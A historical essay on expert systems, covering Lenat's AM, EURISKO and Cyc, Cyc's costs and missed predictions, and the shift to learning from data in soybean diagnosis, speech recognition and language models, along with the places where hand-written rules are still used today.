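Before Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs that made discoveries. The first, AM, was his 1976 doctoral project and searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM found the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped finding interesting ideas. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen rules of thumb, and that each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If so, AM could make only about as many discoveries as it had rules.

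His next program, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb. It designed fleets for a tabletop game of space battles, and Lenat won the game's tournament with them in 1981 and 1982. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win because he had gone through the program's results every morning, deleting bad rules and adding better ones. Without his help, EURISKO too eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can borrow ideas from a huge stock of everyday knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of surrounding an infection like an enemy army. Other researchers could not easily check this diagnosis, since Lenat never published the code of either program. Critics complained in 1984 that he had not described AM well enough for anyone to rebuild it.

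Lenat thought the brittleness of expert systems had the same cause. He often told a story about a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. More medical rules would not have prevented this mistake. The program lacked the fact that cars don't catch diseases, which no medical expert would think to mention.

His third reason was that a program needed common sense before it could get more of it from books. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such questions, but that anyone who knew a little about police and demonstrators could settle them easily. His solution was to write about a million statements by hand, a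 "critical mass" that Cyc would use from the mid-1990s to learn by reading.

We can test this claim. While people enter everything by hand, a program's knowledge should grow roughly in proportion to their work. Once the program can read, each new fact should help it understand more text, so its knowledge should start to grow much faster than the work does.

### How Cyc stores a piece of common sense

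Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a description of the system by the company Lenat founded to continue it, shows how Cyc represents the fact that dogs have four legs:

`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

The first term means that each member of one group is related in a certain way to a certain number of members of another. The other terms fill in the details, so together they mean that every dog has four legs that are anatomical parts of that dog.

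In standard logic, a dog that had lost a leg would contradict the statement that dogs have four legs, and a contradiction allows a program to prove anything. Cyc therefore treats most of its statements as defaults, which hold unless something more specific overrides them. Its inference engine collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. If neither side is stronger, it draws no conclusion.

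Cyc originally used certainty factors, as MYCIN had. Lenat gave them up because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Builders of expert systems were already adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly beat another. In Cyc, people instead write statements such as "A is less likely than B".

Every statement also belongs to at least one context, a set of statements that share the same assumptions. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This belongs in a context that assumes healthy people and enough light. In total darkness you can't see anything, and during heart surgery you can see a heart. Cyc can hold all of these statements because it requires consistency only within a context. If the engine uses a statement from one context in another, it has to carry over any assumption the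 two don't share.

Cycorp explains that if two experts disagree, Cyc can also store their rules in separate contexts and report what each would advise and why. This might have helped with the Dipmeter Advisor, whose experts worked in different ways.

Haigh suggests in *Communications of the ACM* that Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. Inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation, because Lenat had abandoned that aim by 1995. But using contexts added work. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement.

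Speed was another difficulty. A general reasoning engine is very slow with millions of statements, so Cyc's developers wrote more than 1,100 others, each for a particular kind of problem. They eventually found that the system ran faster with the most general engine switched off.

### How fast the knowledge grew

In 1985 Lenat planned to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, which he expected to take about 150 person-years. The team soon decided that the articles mattered less than the knowledge readers already needed in order to understand them. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Haigh gives Lenat's estimate as 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

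By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years entering about a million statements, or 10,000 per person-year. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project from 2025, Liu puts the later totals at 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 per person-year. Lenat's higher estimate of the work was about right, and Cyc had more than 100 times as many statements as the minimum he gave in 1986. But the rate had risen by only half, and these totals don't suggest that Cyc had begun to learn by reading.

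The comparison is rough because the number of statements is a poor measure of knowledge, and a better-designed knowledge base may contain fewer of them. Lenat called the exact number a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and its developers could have written a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Instead, they wrote one general statement that different professions seldom overlap, and about a thousand statements that each place one occupation in a wider group.

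The statements also vary greatly in difficulty. Lenat estimated elsewhere that writing one rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing. Someone working 1,800 hours a year could write only 1,350 rules at that pace, so most of the million statements must have been much simpler. Later totals may include material that nobody at Cyc wrote, since Cycorp has automated tools for importing other organisations' knowledge bases.

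The early effort is uncertain too. Lenat mentions dozens of people entering knowledge, and if 36 of them had worked for the whole decade, the total would have been 360 person-years instead of 100. The rate in 1995 would then have been under 3,000 statements per person-year, and the later average about five times as high. Liu's estimates also suggest an improvement, with the cost per statement falling from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. But by then Cycorp was concentrating on commercial clients, and turning a company's written procedures into logic is easier than working out what everybody knows. A fivefold gain over a quarter of a century could easily come from better tools and practice, and is much smaller than would be expected from a program that had begun to teach itself.

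### Who paid, and how much

Accounts of Cyc's cost differ widely. Liu gives a total of $200 million. Haigh gives over $500 million and a staff of 400 researchers, and says both came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

Haigh's figures almost certainly describe the whole consortium. According to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992), MCC's entire budget was about $55 million a year, which comes to $550 million over ten years. MCC had about 400 people. If all of them had worked on Cyc for ten years, they would have put in 4,000 person-years, 40 times what Lenat reported.

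Cycorp, which took over the project when MCC declined in the mid-1990s, gives figures that are not much clearer. An undated company page says $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade, which would be $1 million for each of Lenat's person-years. Liu found a total of only $60 million as late as 2002. In 2021, however, Cycorp put the total cost at $250 million, fairly close to Liu's overall total. A total of between $200 million and $250 million seems most likely.

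### What customers used Cyc for

Much of Cycorp's early income came from the American military and intelligence agencies. One product was a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 700 terrorist groups, which analysts could query in formal English. Later customers were mostly companies and hospitals. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a bank's search for insider trading, in which Cyc deduced from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and inferred that they knew each other.

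The best example of what common sense could add is a Cleveland Clinic project that used Cyc to help researchers find suitable patients in its records. Suppose a researcher asks for patients who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017. Cyc has a general rule that a part removed from an object usually can't be removed again. No patient could have had the operation in both years, so the researcher must have meant "or". A programmer could easily write a special rule for this case, but only after thinking of it. Cyc already had a rule that covered it, though nobody had written that rule with hospitals in mind.

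Cycorp claims that a new application typically needs less than 1 percent new knowledge, and that more than 95 percent of what Cyc uses in an answer was entered years earlier. If so, Lenat was right that broad knowledge makes each further system less work to build. But the percentages don't show that all the old knowledge was necessary. For example, Cyc may use a statement that patients are people, but an ordinary hospital program would work well without it.

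Some former employees had similar doubts. In online comments that Liu quotes, one suspected that clients were often getting narrow solutions that experts had built "the hard way inside of Cyc". Another recalled programmers working late to write special procedures for a demonstration, which Lenat then took for general reasoning. The comments are weak evidence because they are anonymous and cover only some projects, but they are consistent with how the company describes its work. For a new client, Cycorp's staff interview experts and enter what they learn, and the client then maintains it, much as knowledge engineers and their customers did in the 1980s. At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Lenat called Cycorp "the last surviving large expert system company".

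### The missed predictions

Lenat and the journalists who interviewed him gave several dates for when Cyc would start to learn by itself.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc will learn more easily by reading than from people | About 1 million hand-entered statements by 1995 |
| Late 1990s | General intelligence by 2020 or 2025 | No public evidence of it |
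| 2001 | With the public's help, 100 million statements by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | About 30 million by the early 2020s |
| 2001 | Everything that humanity knows by about 2011 | Cyc still could not learn reliably by reading |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of what remained to be added concerned particular fields such as finance or oncology. If there was a threshold for general knowledge, Cyc should have passed it by then. Yet in 2021 Cycorp still called understanding ordinary language "the next frontier". According to Lenat's last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus and posted in 2023, people were still checking every statement by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

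The main obstacle was turning English into Cyc's logic. In 1994 Cyc's builders reported that it could work out the grammar of about 75 percent of the sentences in *USA Today* news stories. In 2006 another system extracted new facts from text and used Cyc to check them, but only about half of the facts it extracted were correct. A program with that error rate still needs people to check everything it learns, and its mistakes can make it misread later texts.

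As Lenat originally argued, reading evidently requires a great deal of knowledge, but he was wrong that people had to write it down first. Programs that learn from large amounts of text now usually work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the demonstrators, without relying on hand-written common sense. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that chatbots were often better than Cyc at understanding language, and they proposed combining the two.

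### Failure, or an unfinished test?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. He finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, or that its common sense gave Cycorp any advantage over companies selling ordinary expert systems and database tools. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had gone further in 2015, calling Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Liu does credit Cycorp with staying in business for decades, which is unusual for a small technology company and which the leading vendors of shells did not manage.

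Cycorp argues that neural networks, the programs behind most recent progress in AI, also stalled for decades because they needed faster computers and more data. It says that expert systems needed those and about 150 other advances, and that it has now made all of those advances. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a long delay proves a method hopeless. But neural networks regained support by doing well on tests that anyone could check, and Cycorp has published no comparable results.

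Others have defended Cyc's aim more than its results. The economist Robin Hanson took Cyc's side in a 2008 argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Marcus told *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that Cyc was "a serious effort to grapple with the subtlety" of everyday reasoning, but added that he did not know what would come of it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Michael Witbrock, formerly a senior figure at Cycorp. It is good evidence that serious researchers still want what Lenat wanted, but its call for a new resource suggests that Cyc did not meet the need.

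Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well Cyc reasons. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base to the public in 2001 and a larger part to researchers later, but withdrew the first in 2017 and the second around 2019. It also took most of its technical documentation offline. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, and that outsiders could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense. One useful test would be to run the same application with and without Cyc's general knowledge and compare the answers. Without a test like this, we can't tell whether Cyc's common sense helps customers much.

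Cycorp's website in 2026 mainly advertises software for hospitals. *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* lists programs that plan staffing, record charges and handle insurers' refusals to pay, and says that more than 200 hospitals trust the company's products. Cycorp also claims that one program can forecast what care a patient will need after leaving with 90 percent accuracy, starting six hours into the stay, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Another page, *The Next Generation of AI*, offers to preserve employees' knowledge before they retire, which is what Schlumberger wanted from the Dipmeter Advisor.

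None of this suggests that Cyc has learned to read by itself. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of evidence, because a company that had achieved Lenat's main goal would have had good reason to demonstrate it. The result counts strongly against the thresholds Lenat named, which went up to about 10 million facts. It cannot rule out a higher threshold, and it comes from one team using one design. But a higher threshold would be of little practical use, because reaching it would take too long. At Cyc's average rate, a staff of 100 would need about 47 more years, or 4,700 person-years, to go from 30 million statements to the 100 million that Lenat once thought a typical person knows.

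## What replaced hand-written rules, and why could it grow?

Cyc's staff could not write statements fast enough to give a program broad knowledge. The methods that replaced hand-written rules have the computer do most of that work by finding patterns in examples, recordings or text. The idea predates the expert-systems boom, and its best-known early test involved diseased soybean plants.

### Rules learned from diagnosed cases

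In the mid-1970s, researchers at the University of Illinois produced two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, who explained how to recognise each disease. A learning program called AQ11 produced the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. Each case listed the disease and 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. The program looked for combinations of features that fitted the cases of one disease and excluded the rest. Michalski and Chilausky published the comparison in 1980 as *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*.

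The 1980 paper covers 15 diseases, according to Mooney (1990), who later used the same data. The results below, for 340 test cases, come from *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, a 1983 report by Michalski, Davis and colleagues on the system developed from that work.

| | Expert's rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
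| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The expert's rules nearly always listed the right disease, but ranked it first in only about 244 cases, compared with 332 for the learned rules. Jacobsen evidently knew which symptoms mattered, but the rules were much worse at weighing one disease against another, the part of the job experts find hardest to put into words.

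Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports a similar result from an earlier run. In 1976 the program learned from 307 cases of 19 diseases and then misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. Jacobsen's rules were right 83 percent of the time. After seeing these results, Jacobsen worked hard to improve the rules and reached 93 percent, then gave up and adopted the computer's rules for reference.

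The learned rules were not always ones a person would write. The rule for a disease called purple seed stain has two alternatives, and the second requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of purple. It presumably worked because no other disease in the data fitted that description, so it could easily have misclassified a new disease. Learning from examples made rules easier to produce and more accurate, but they could still be brittle.

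The comparison also has weaknesses. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 started with background knowledge the researchers got from experts, so it was not learning from cases alone. Marion Edwards tried to repeat the test but could not reproduce the scores of the expert's rules, and found that the public data differed from the original. Edwards's notes, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, show that one published rule required unusually low rainfall, although nearly all the recorded cases of that disease had normal or heavy rain. If this mistake was in the rules tested, and not just in the printed version, Jacobsen's score was too low. But people who write rules by hand make such mistakes, and a program that checks its rules against the data should catch them.

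Ben-David and Mandel ran a small test that involved no background knowledge. They had business students grade 100 imaginary lecturers on four qualities, then write rules that would reproduce the grades. Most students finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 70 percent of each student's grades and tested them on the rest. The average squared error was 1.27 for the students' own rules, 0.55 and 0.53 for two of the models, and 0.32 for a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Students are not experts, and knowledge engineers would have revised the rules several times, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the students described their own judgments less accurately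 than a program could after seeing about 70 of them.

Some people doubted that experts who couldn't explain their decisions could choose good examples. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie answered that experience showed such experts could, and cited the soybean results. The article discloses that Michie was a director of a company that sold a learning program, but other people had done the soybean work.

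Yet this method did not save the expert-systems industry. In 1989 Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, wrote that companies seemed unconvinced that machine learning could help them, and Ben-David and Mandel thought this was still largely true several years later. One likely reason is that few companies had hundreds of past decisions recorded in a consistent form. The method also worked best for choosing from a fixed list, whereas XCON had to lay out a whole computer. And people still had to decide which features to record. Dhar calls this a new bottleneck, because someone had to turn every scan or doctor's note into a list of features before a program could learn from it.

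### Probabilities instead of certainty factors

Judea Pearl set out a compromise, probabilistic networks, in a 1988 book. An expert draws a diagram with arrows leading from causes to effects, and each item has a table showing how its probability depends on its direct causes. The program then uses the laws of probability to update the other probabilities when new evidence arrives.

This fixes the double counting in MYCIN. Suppose an infection causes fever, and fever causes both sweating and a fast pulse. If two rules each treat one of these signs as evidence of infection at 0.4, combining the certainty factors gives 0.64. In a network, the arrows show that both signs come from the fever. Once a thermometer has confirmed the fever, the sweating and fast pulse add no further evidence of infection.

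The tables can be large, however. An effect with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities unless the builder finds a shortcut, and MYCIN's experts had been reluctant to give two numbers per rule. Programs could estimate the probabilities from records, and later they could estimate the arrows too. Experts could therefore still contribute to the networks, but the networks also worked better with more data.

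### Speech recognition without a grammar

Speech recognition is a clearer case of statistics displacing hand-written knowledge. In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell recommended using six levels of knowledge, from the sounds to the meaning of sentences. The Pentagon's research agency then funded several laboratories to try this. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built Hearsay, in which each module contributed one kind of expertise. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that people expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI.

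A group at IBM treated the task as a problem in probability instead. Its leader, Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, explains that the program looked for the words W that were most likely given the recorded sound A. This means finding the words with the highest value of:

P(A given W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. A linguist in the group offered to "just make a little grammar" for the second term but never did. The group instead counted three-word sequences in IBM's correspondence.

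Suppose, for example, that a recording fits "we need to" and "we need two" equally well. In the sample text, "we need" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "to" 400 times and by "two" five times. The program therefore prefers "to" by 80 to 1, without any rule about verbs or numbers. But a sequence missing from the sample gets a probability of zero, so the program can never recognise it. IBM solved this by combining that estimate with how often the sequence's last word followed the one before it, and how often it occurred at all.

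By 1984 the group had a system that could take dictation in close to real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary, if the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice. Jelinek and colleagues were still "sure" that some kind of grammar would do better than counting. They tried adding parts of speech to the calculation, but it didn't help.

Accuracy improved quickly over the following years. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a survey from the early 1990s, reports that the share of words that programs got wrong had fallen by a factor of more than five in a decade, and that ordinary workstations could handle continuous speech from any speaker. By then Reddy's laboratory had also switched to statistical methods, and its Sphinx-II system was the most accurate in the Pentagon's 1992 tests.

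Hand-written grammars were doing badly at about the same time. *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994) describes a 1990 study that tested some of the best American programs for analysing sentences. The programs had to find the correct analysis of news-agency sentences of at most 13 words, and most of them failed on more than 60 percent. In 1992 the developer of another well-known program tried it on the same sentences, and it failed on 70 percent.

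These figures do not come from a direct contest between the two methods, and accounts of the early contests differ. Jelinek says the best system in the Pentagon's 1970s project was Dragon, which was statistical, and he puts its rival Harpy among the systems with hand-written rules. Huang and colleagues, who include Dragon's designer and the head of the laboratory that built both systems, say Dragon and Harpy were based on the same simple principle. Later evidence is much clearer, since the leading products all used statistical methods.

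In 1987 the IBM group turned to translation. None of them spoke French when they started, but the Canadian parliament published its debates in both English and French, so the program could learn which words and phrases corresponded. An anonymous reviewer rejected their first paper in 1988, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." In 2009 Jelinek wrote that the statistical approach was clearly dominant in both speech and translation, with linguists' knowledge added where it fitted.

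### How language models get their knowledge

IBM's program predicted a word from the two words before it. A large language model also learns by predicting what comes next, but it can use thousands of earlier words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

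A medical article might say, "The culture grew a gram-negative rod that could not tolerate oxygen, most likely…" A model that has learned something like MYCIN's rule will give "Bacteroides" a higher probability as the next word than one that hasn't, so training pushes the model towards that knowledge. The same process can teach it that cars don't catch measles. Nobody has to choose features or write rules. Dhar cites a conjecture that predicting text is just hard enough that a model must learn a great deal about the world to do it well.

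Feigenbaum had argued that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows, and language models support this. Senator describes them as another way of capturing knowledge, this time from the text on the internet. Building them does not require knowledge engineers. People wrote that text by hand for other people to read, and the builders of language models did not have to pay experts to rewrite it as rules.

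One drawback of the change is that a language model's knowledge is very hard to inspect, because it is spread across the model's weights. With MYCIN, a physician could type WHY and see the rule that the system was using. Senator notes that nobody has curated a language model's knowledge either, and some of it may be wrong.

### Labour against computing

Cyc's history suggests that hand-built knowledge grows roughly in line with the skilled labour people put into it. Learned knowledge depends mainly on data and computing, which both became far cheaper.

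Huang and colleagues give the usual estimate that the computing available for a given price doubles every 12 to 18 months. Even at the slower rate, it grows about 100-fold in ten years and 100,000-fold in 25. Cyc's output per person-year rose at most about fivefold over a similar period. Each further gain from learning takes more data and computing than the last, so 100,000 times the computing yields less than 100,000 times the knowledge. But computing grew so much faster than Cyc's output that learning could use it very inefficiently and still overtake people writing rules.

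The supply of data grew too. Learning programs could use the records that companies stored in relational databases. The web then supplied more text than anyone could have commissioned. By 2014, speech systems were learning from thousands of hours of recordings and trillions of words.

Learning still needed human labour, but the workers were easier to find and their results easier to reuse. In 1987 IBM paid for a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure. It wanted quantity more than quality, on the theory that mistakes would cancel out. Jelinek says the work was done by "Lancaster housewives led by a high school drop-out". Other researchers could train quite different programs on a collection like this.

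Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on programs that learn by trial and error, argued in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In his account, this helps at first and is satisfying, but progress eventually stalls. The breakthrough then comes from a general method, either search or learning, that keeps improving as computing gets cheaper. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer the approach that loses. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

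The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks, for example, can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because their designers built that ability into the network's structure. People also had to collect and label the training pictures. Brooks added that computing was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate, and that relying on ever more of it uses a great deal of energy. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling also objected that programs with few examples need more built-in human knowledge than those with plentiful data.

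Brooks and Welling are right that learning programs contain a lot of human design. The soybean experiment fits Welling's point, since AQ11 had only a few hundred cases and began with some of the experts' knowledge. But neither reply is a strong defense of expert systems. The designers of an image-recognition network build in a few general assumptions about pictures and don't have to extend them for every new object, whereas XCON's maintainers had to describe each new product. Sutton's argument is therefore strongest against the thousands of separate hand-written facts and rules that expert systems relied on.

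### How long the change took

Senator counted paper titles at two conferences of the American AI association, AAAI and IAAI. AAAI is mainly for research. Until 1997, IAAI accepted only applications that were already in use. The table shows some of the counts.

| Year | Conference | Words in title | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | AAAI | "Expert" | 8 |
| 1982 | AAAI | "Expert" | 9 |
| 1984 | AAAI | "Expert" | 2 |
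| 1989 | IAAI | "Expert" | 6 of 30 |
| 1991 | IAAI | "Expert" | 8 of 21 |
| 1992 | IAAI | "Expert" | 1 of 19 |
| 1994 | IAAI | "Expert" | 5 of 16 |
| 1996 | IAAI | "Expert" | 4 of 18 |
| 2022 | AAAI | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 1 |
| 2023 | AAAI | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 2 |
| 2024 | AAAI | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 72 |
| 2025 | AAAI | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 264 |

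The numbers for expert systems and language models are not directly comparable, because AAAI is now a much larger conference. Titles are a crude guide, since many papers about expert systems used other terms. But the counts suggest that researchers lost interest well before users did. The term "expert systems" had disappeared from AAAI titles by the time IAAI began in 1989, yet it appeared in more than a third of IAAI titles in 1991.

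Research on language shifted towards learning from data in the 1990s. Kenneth Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) cites two independent surveys of papers at the field's main meetings and calls the shift striking and no longer controversial. Church thought the field switched between theories of language and learning from data about every 20 years, and might return to theories in the 2010s. Instead, neural networks extended what programs could learn from data.

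How long learning took to become dominant after the collapse depends on the field. In speech recognition, statistical methods were already ahead by 1992, about five years after expert-system vendors began to fail. For AI as a whole, Senator dates the major breakthrough to 2012, 25 years after the 1987 collapse, when neural networks suddenly improved at recognising images. Language models came to dominate research about a decade later.

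Learning programs can't have caused the collapse, because few companies were using them in 1987. They had their effect later, when computers became cheap enough and data plentiful enough to revive the larger hopes of the 1980s. By then researchers already had a method that could use the computing power and the data without a staff of knowledge engineers.

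## Where is hand-built knowledge still used, and has it come back?

People still write facts and rules by hand for much everyday software, but hand-built knowledge has not regained a central role in AI. A method is central if the leading research groups expect it to produce general AI and it accounts for most of the field's funding and papers. Expert systems came close to that role in the early 1980s. By Senator's count, the 1983 AAAI conference had 19 papers in a category for expert systems, and in 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in them.

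Investment now goes mostly to other kinds of AI. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to Senator, who cites Stanford's AI Index, and the total more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These sums cover every kind of AI, but a few companies received much of the money, and the best-funded ones build language models. Language models have also spread from research papers to reports of working systems. At IAAI in 2025, four of the nine papers on applications already in use mentioned them in their titles.

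In a survey by AAAI (2025), 61.8 percent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, working on explicit statements as MYCIN did. But only about 55 percent of the 475 people surveyed answered the questions on reasoning, so the majority was roughly 160 people. Two-thirds of those surveyed were academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and they replied before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures. "Symbolic" also covers much more than hand-built knowledge, including programs that search for proofs or timetables and need few hand-written facts. The AAAI panel called formal reasoning "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI.

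### Who writes the rules now

The table shows the main places where explicit rules and facts are still used. An ontology sets out the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, for example that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. A knowledge graph is a network of facts about particular things, for example that Paris is the capital of France.

| Use | Who writes the knowledge | What happens when it changes |
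|---|---|---|
| Business-rule engines, which approve loans or insurance claims | Analysts and managers in the department that sets the policy | They edit and test the rule, and the rest of the program stays the same |
| Product configurators | The manufacturer's engineers and product managers | Somebody has to describe each new part before customers can order it |
| Tax software | The publisher's tax specialists and programmers | They revise the rules for each tax year |
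| Clinical alerts | Hospital physicians and pharmacists, and companies that sell drug databases | The program gives outdated warnings, or misses new dangers, until somebody updates it |
| Medical and biological ontologies | Curators who read the research, with help from specialists | They publish a new version, which hospitals and laboratories then have to install |
| Knowledge graphs | Volunteers, company staff and software that collects facts from other sources | People or programs correct the facts one at a time |

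The first three uses avoid the worst of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A loan limit or a tax rate is correct because a manager or a legislature decided it, so nobody has to find out how an expert thinks. Most of the rules for a configurator come from the company that designed the parts. Someone still has to maintain the rules, but learning them from data would often work poorly. When a new tax law takes effect, for example, there are no past returns filed under it.

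Feigenbaum's standard example of a widespread expert system was TurboTax, which helps Americans fill in their tax returns and had sold millions of copies by the late 1980s. When he was asked about it at the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, he guessed it was "probably the same old rule-based system" because taxes don't lend themselves to pattern recognition, though he had not followed what was inside the program. Paul Harmon, who had interviewed its developer, thought it was probably an expert system full of flaws.

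Clinical alerts warn physicians when they are about to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, or two drugs that interact badly. MYCIN grew out of a similar, modest plan for a program to monitor prescriptions. The alerts also avoid one of MYCIN's main problems, because a hospital's records now contain most of the necessary facts and the physician doesn't need to answer 50 questions.

Some medical rules written in the 1970s were still in use two decades later. In 1976 Feigenbaum and his wife, Penny Nii, worked with a lung specialist in San Francisco for about three weeks, adding rules to EMYCIN as they went through more than 200 old cases. They ended up with about 400 rules, which the specialist's hospital licensed in 1979 to a company that made lung-testing machines. In 1996 Feigenbaum, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, went to the Pentagon's clinic with breathing trouble and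 saw his own program's diagnosis come out of the printer. The way physicians interpret such tests probably changes much less from year to year than DEC's catalogue did, which would help explain why these rules lasted.

Explicit knowledge also has more recent uses in science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts ontologies among the foundations of AI for science and describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored background biology and competing hypotheses as statements in logic, then chose and ran experiments that could tell the hypotheses apart.

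Stanford HAI uses an ontology of computer science to count AI papers, and found about 258,000 for 2024. The ontology has 15,000 topics, including recent terms such as "prompt engineering", and 166,000 relationships. One part of the software looks for the topics' names in a paper's title and summary. Another infers related topics from patterns learned from text, and a third removes unlikely topics and adds broader ones. The ontology is useful here, but it would work less well without the learned part.

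### The case that expert systems were absorbed

Many of the industry's pioneers believe that expert systems succeeded so thoroughly that people stopped talking about them. Reid Smith, who had served for 30 years on the committee that selects papers for IAAI, told the Computer History Museum meeting that authors now give expert systems less space because "everybody does it". He compared this to not mentioning whether a program was written in Fortran. Feigenbaum added that people were already changing the name to "knowledge-based systems" by the mid-1980s, and that this name stuck.

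Senator also argues that other software absorbed the technology. Oracle and other database systems, for instance, added rule processing. Senator thinks that stand-alone AI systems were the dead end, and that any AI technology people see as the next breakthrough eventually becomes one tool among many.

The pioneers' own examples are mixed. The copier maker Ricoh built a program that told its telephone staff what to ask a customer with a faulty machine and which manual page to open. One or two people built it in a year or two, and staff in Chicago used it for ten years. Brad Allen of Inference said that a good deal of expert-systems work became the foundation of customer-service software in this way. But Ricoh's program used a probabilistic network of the kind Pearl described, not if-then rules. Allen also pointed out that an engineer given such a task today would probably treat it as a job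 for a search engine. If so, search has replaced part of the technology rather than absorbed it.

Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp noted that a journal called *Expert Systems with Applications* was still publishing, and read out the subjects of two recent papers. One was a real-time expert system that detects suspicious behaviour at cash machines. The other was a "network-based classification framework" for predicting how schizophrenia patients respond to treatment, which sounds more like learning from data, so the journal's name is weak evidence about its contents. Smith's claim that "everybody does it" is plausible but hard to check, because counting papers can't measure the use of ordinary rules if nobody writes papers about them.

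Even if the pioneers are right, absorption is consistent with the claim that the route ended. A route is a method that its supporters expect to lead to much more general AI, and its techniques can remain useful after that expectation has gone. Fortran, Smith's comparison, is still in use, though nobody expects it to produce general intelligence. Developers of other software adopted the inference engine and the practice of keeping rules apart from the main program, but not Lenat's hope that enough hand-written knowledge would eventually let a program learn the rest by itself. The pioneers' evidence does count against a different claim, that expert systems were a mistake that produced nothing useful.

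### Language models as knowledge engineers

Expert systems might return if language models could do the knowledge engineer's work. A model can read a manual and write its contents as rules in minutes. AAAI's panel mentions using a language model to condense complicated information into a decision tree that people can follow. Other researchers are trying to automate the formal part of systems that combine learning with logic, as in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026).

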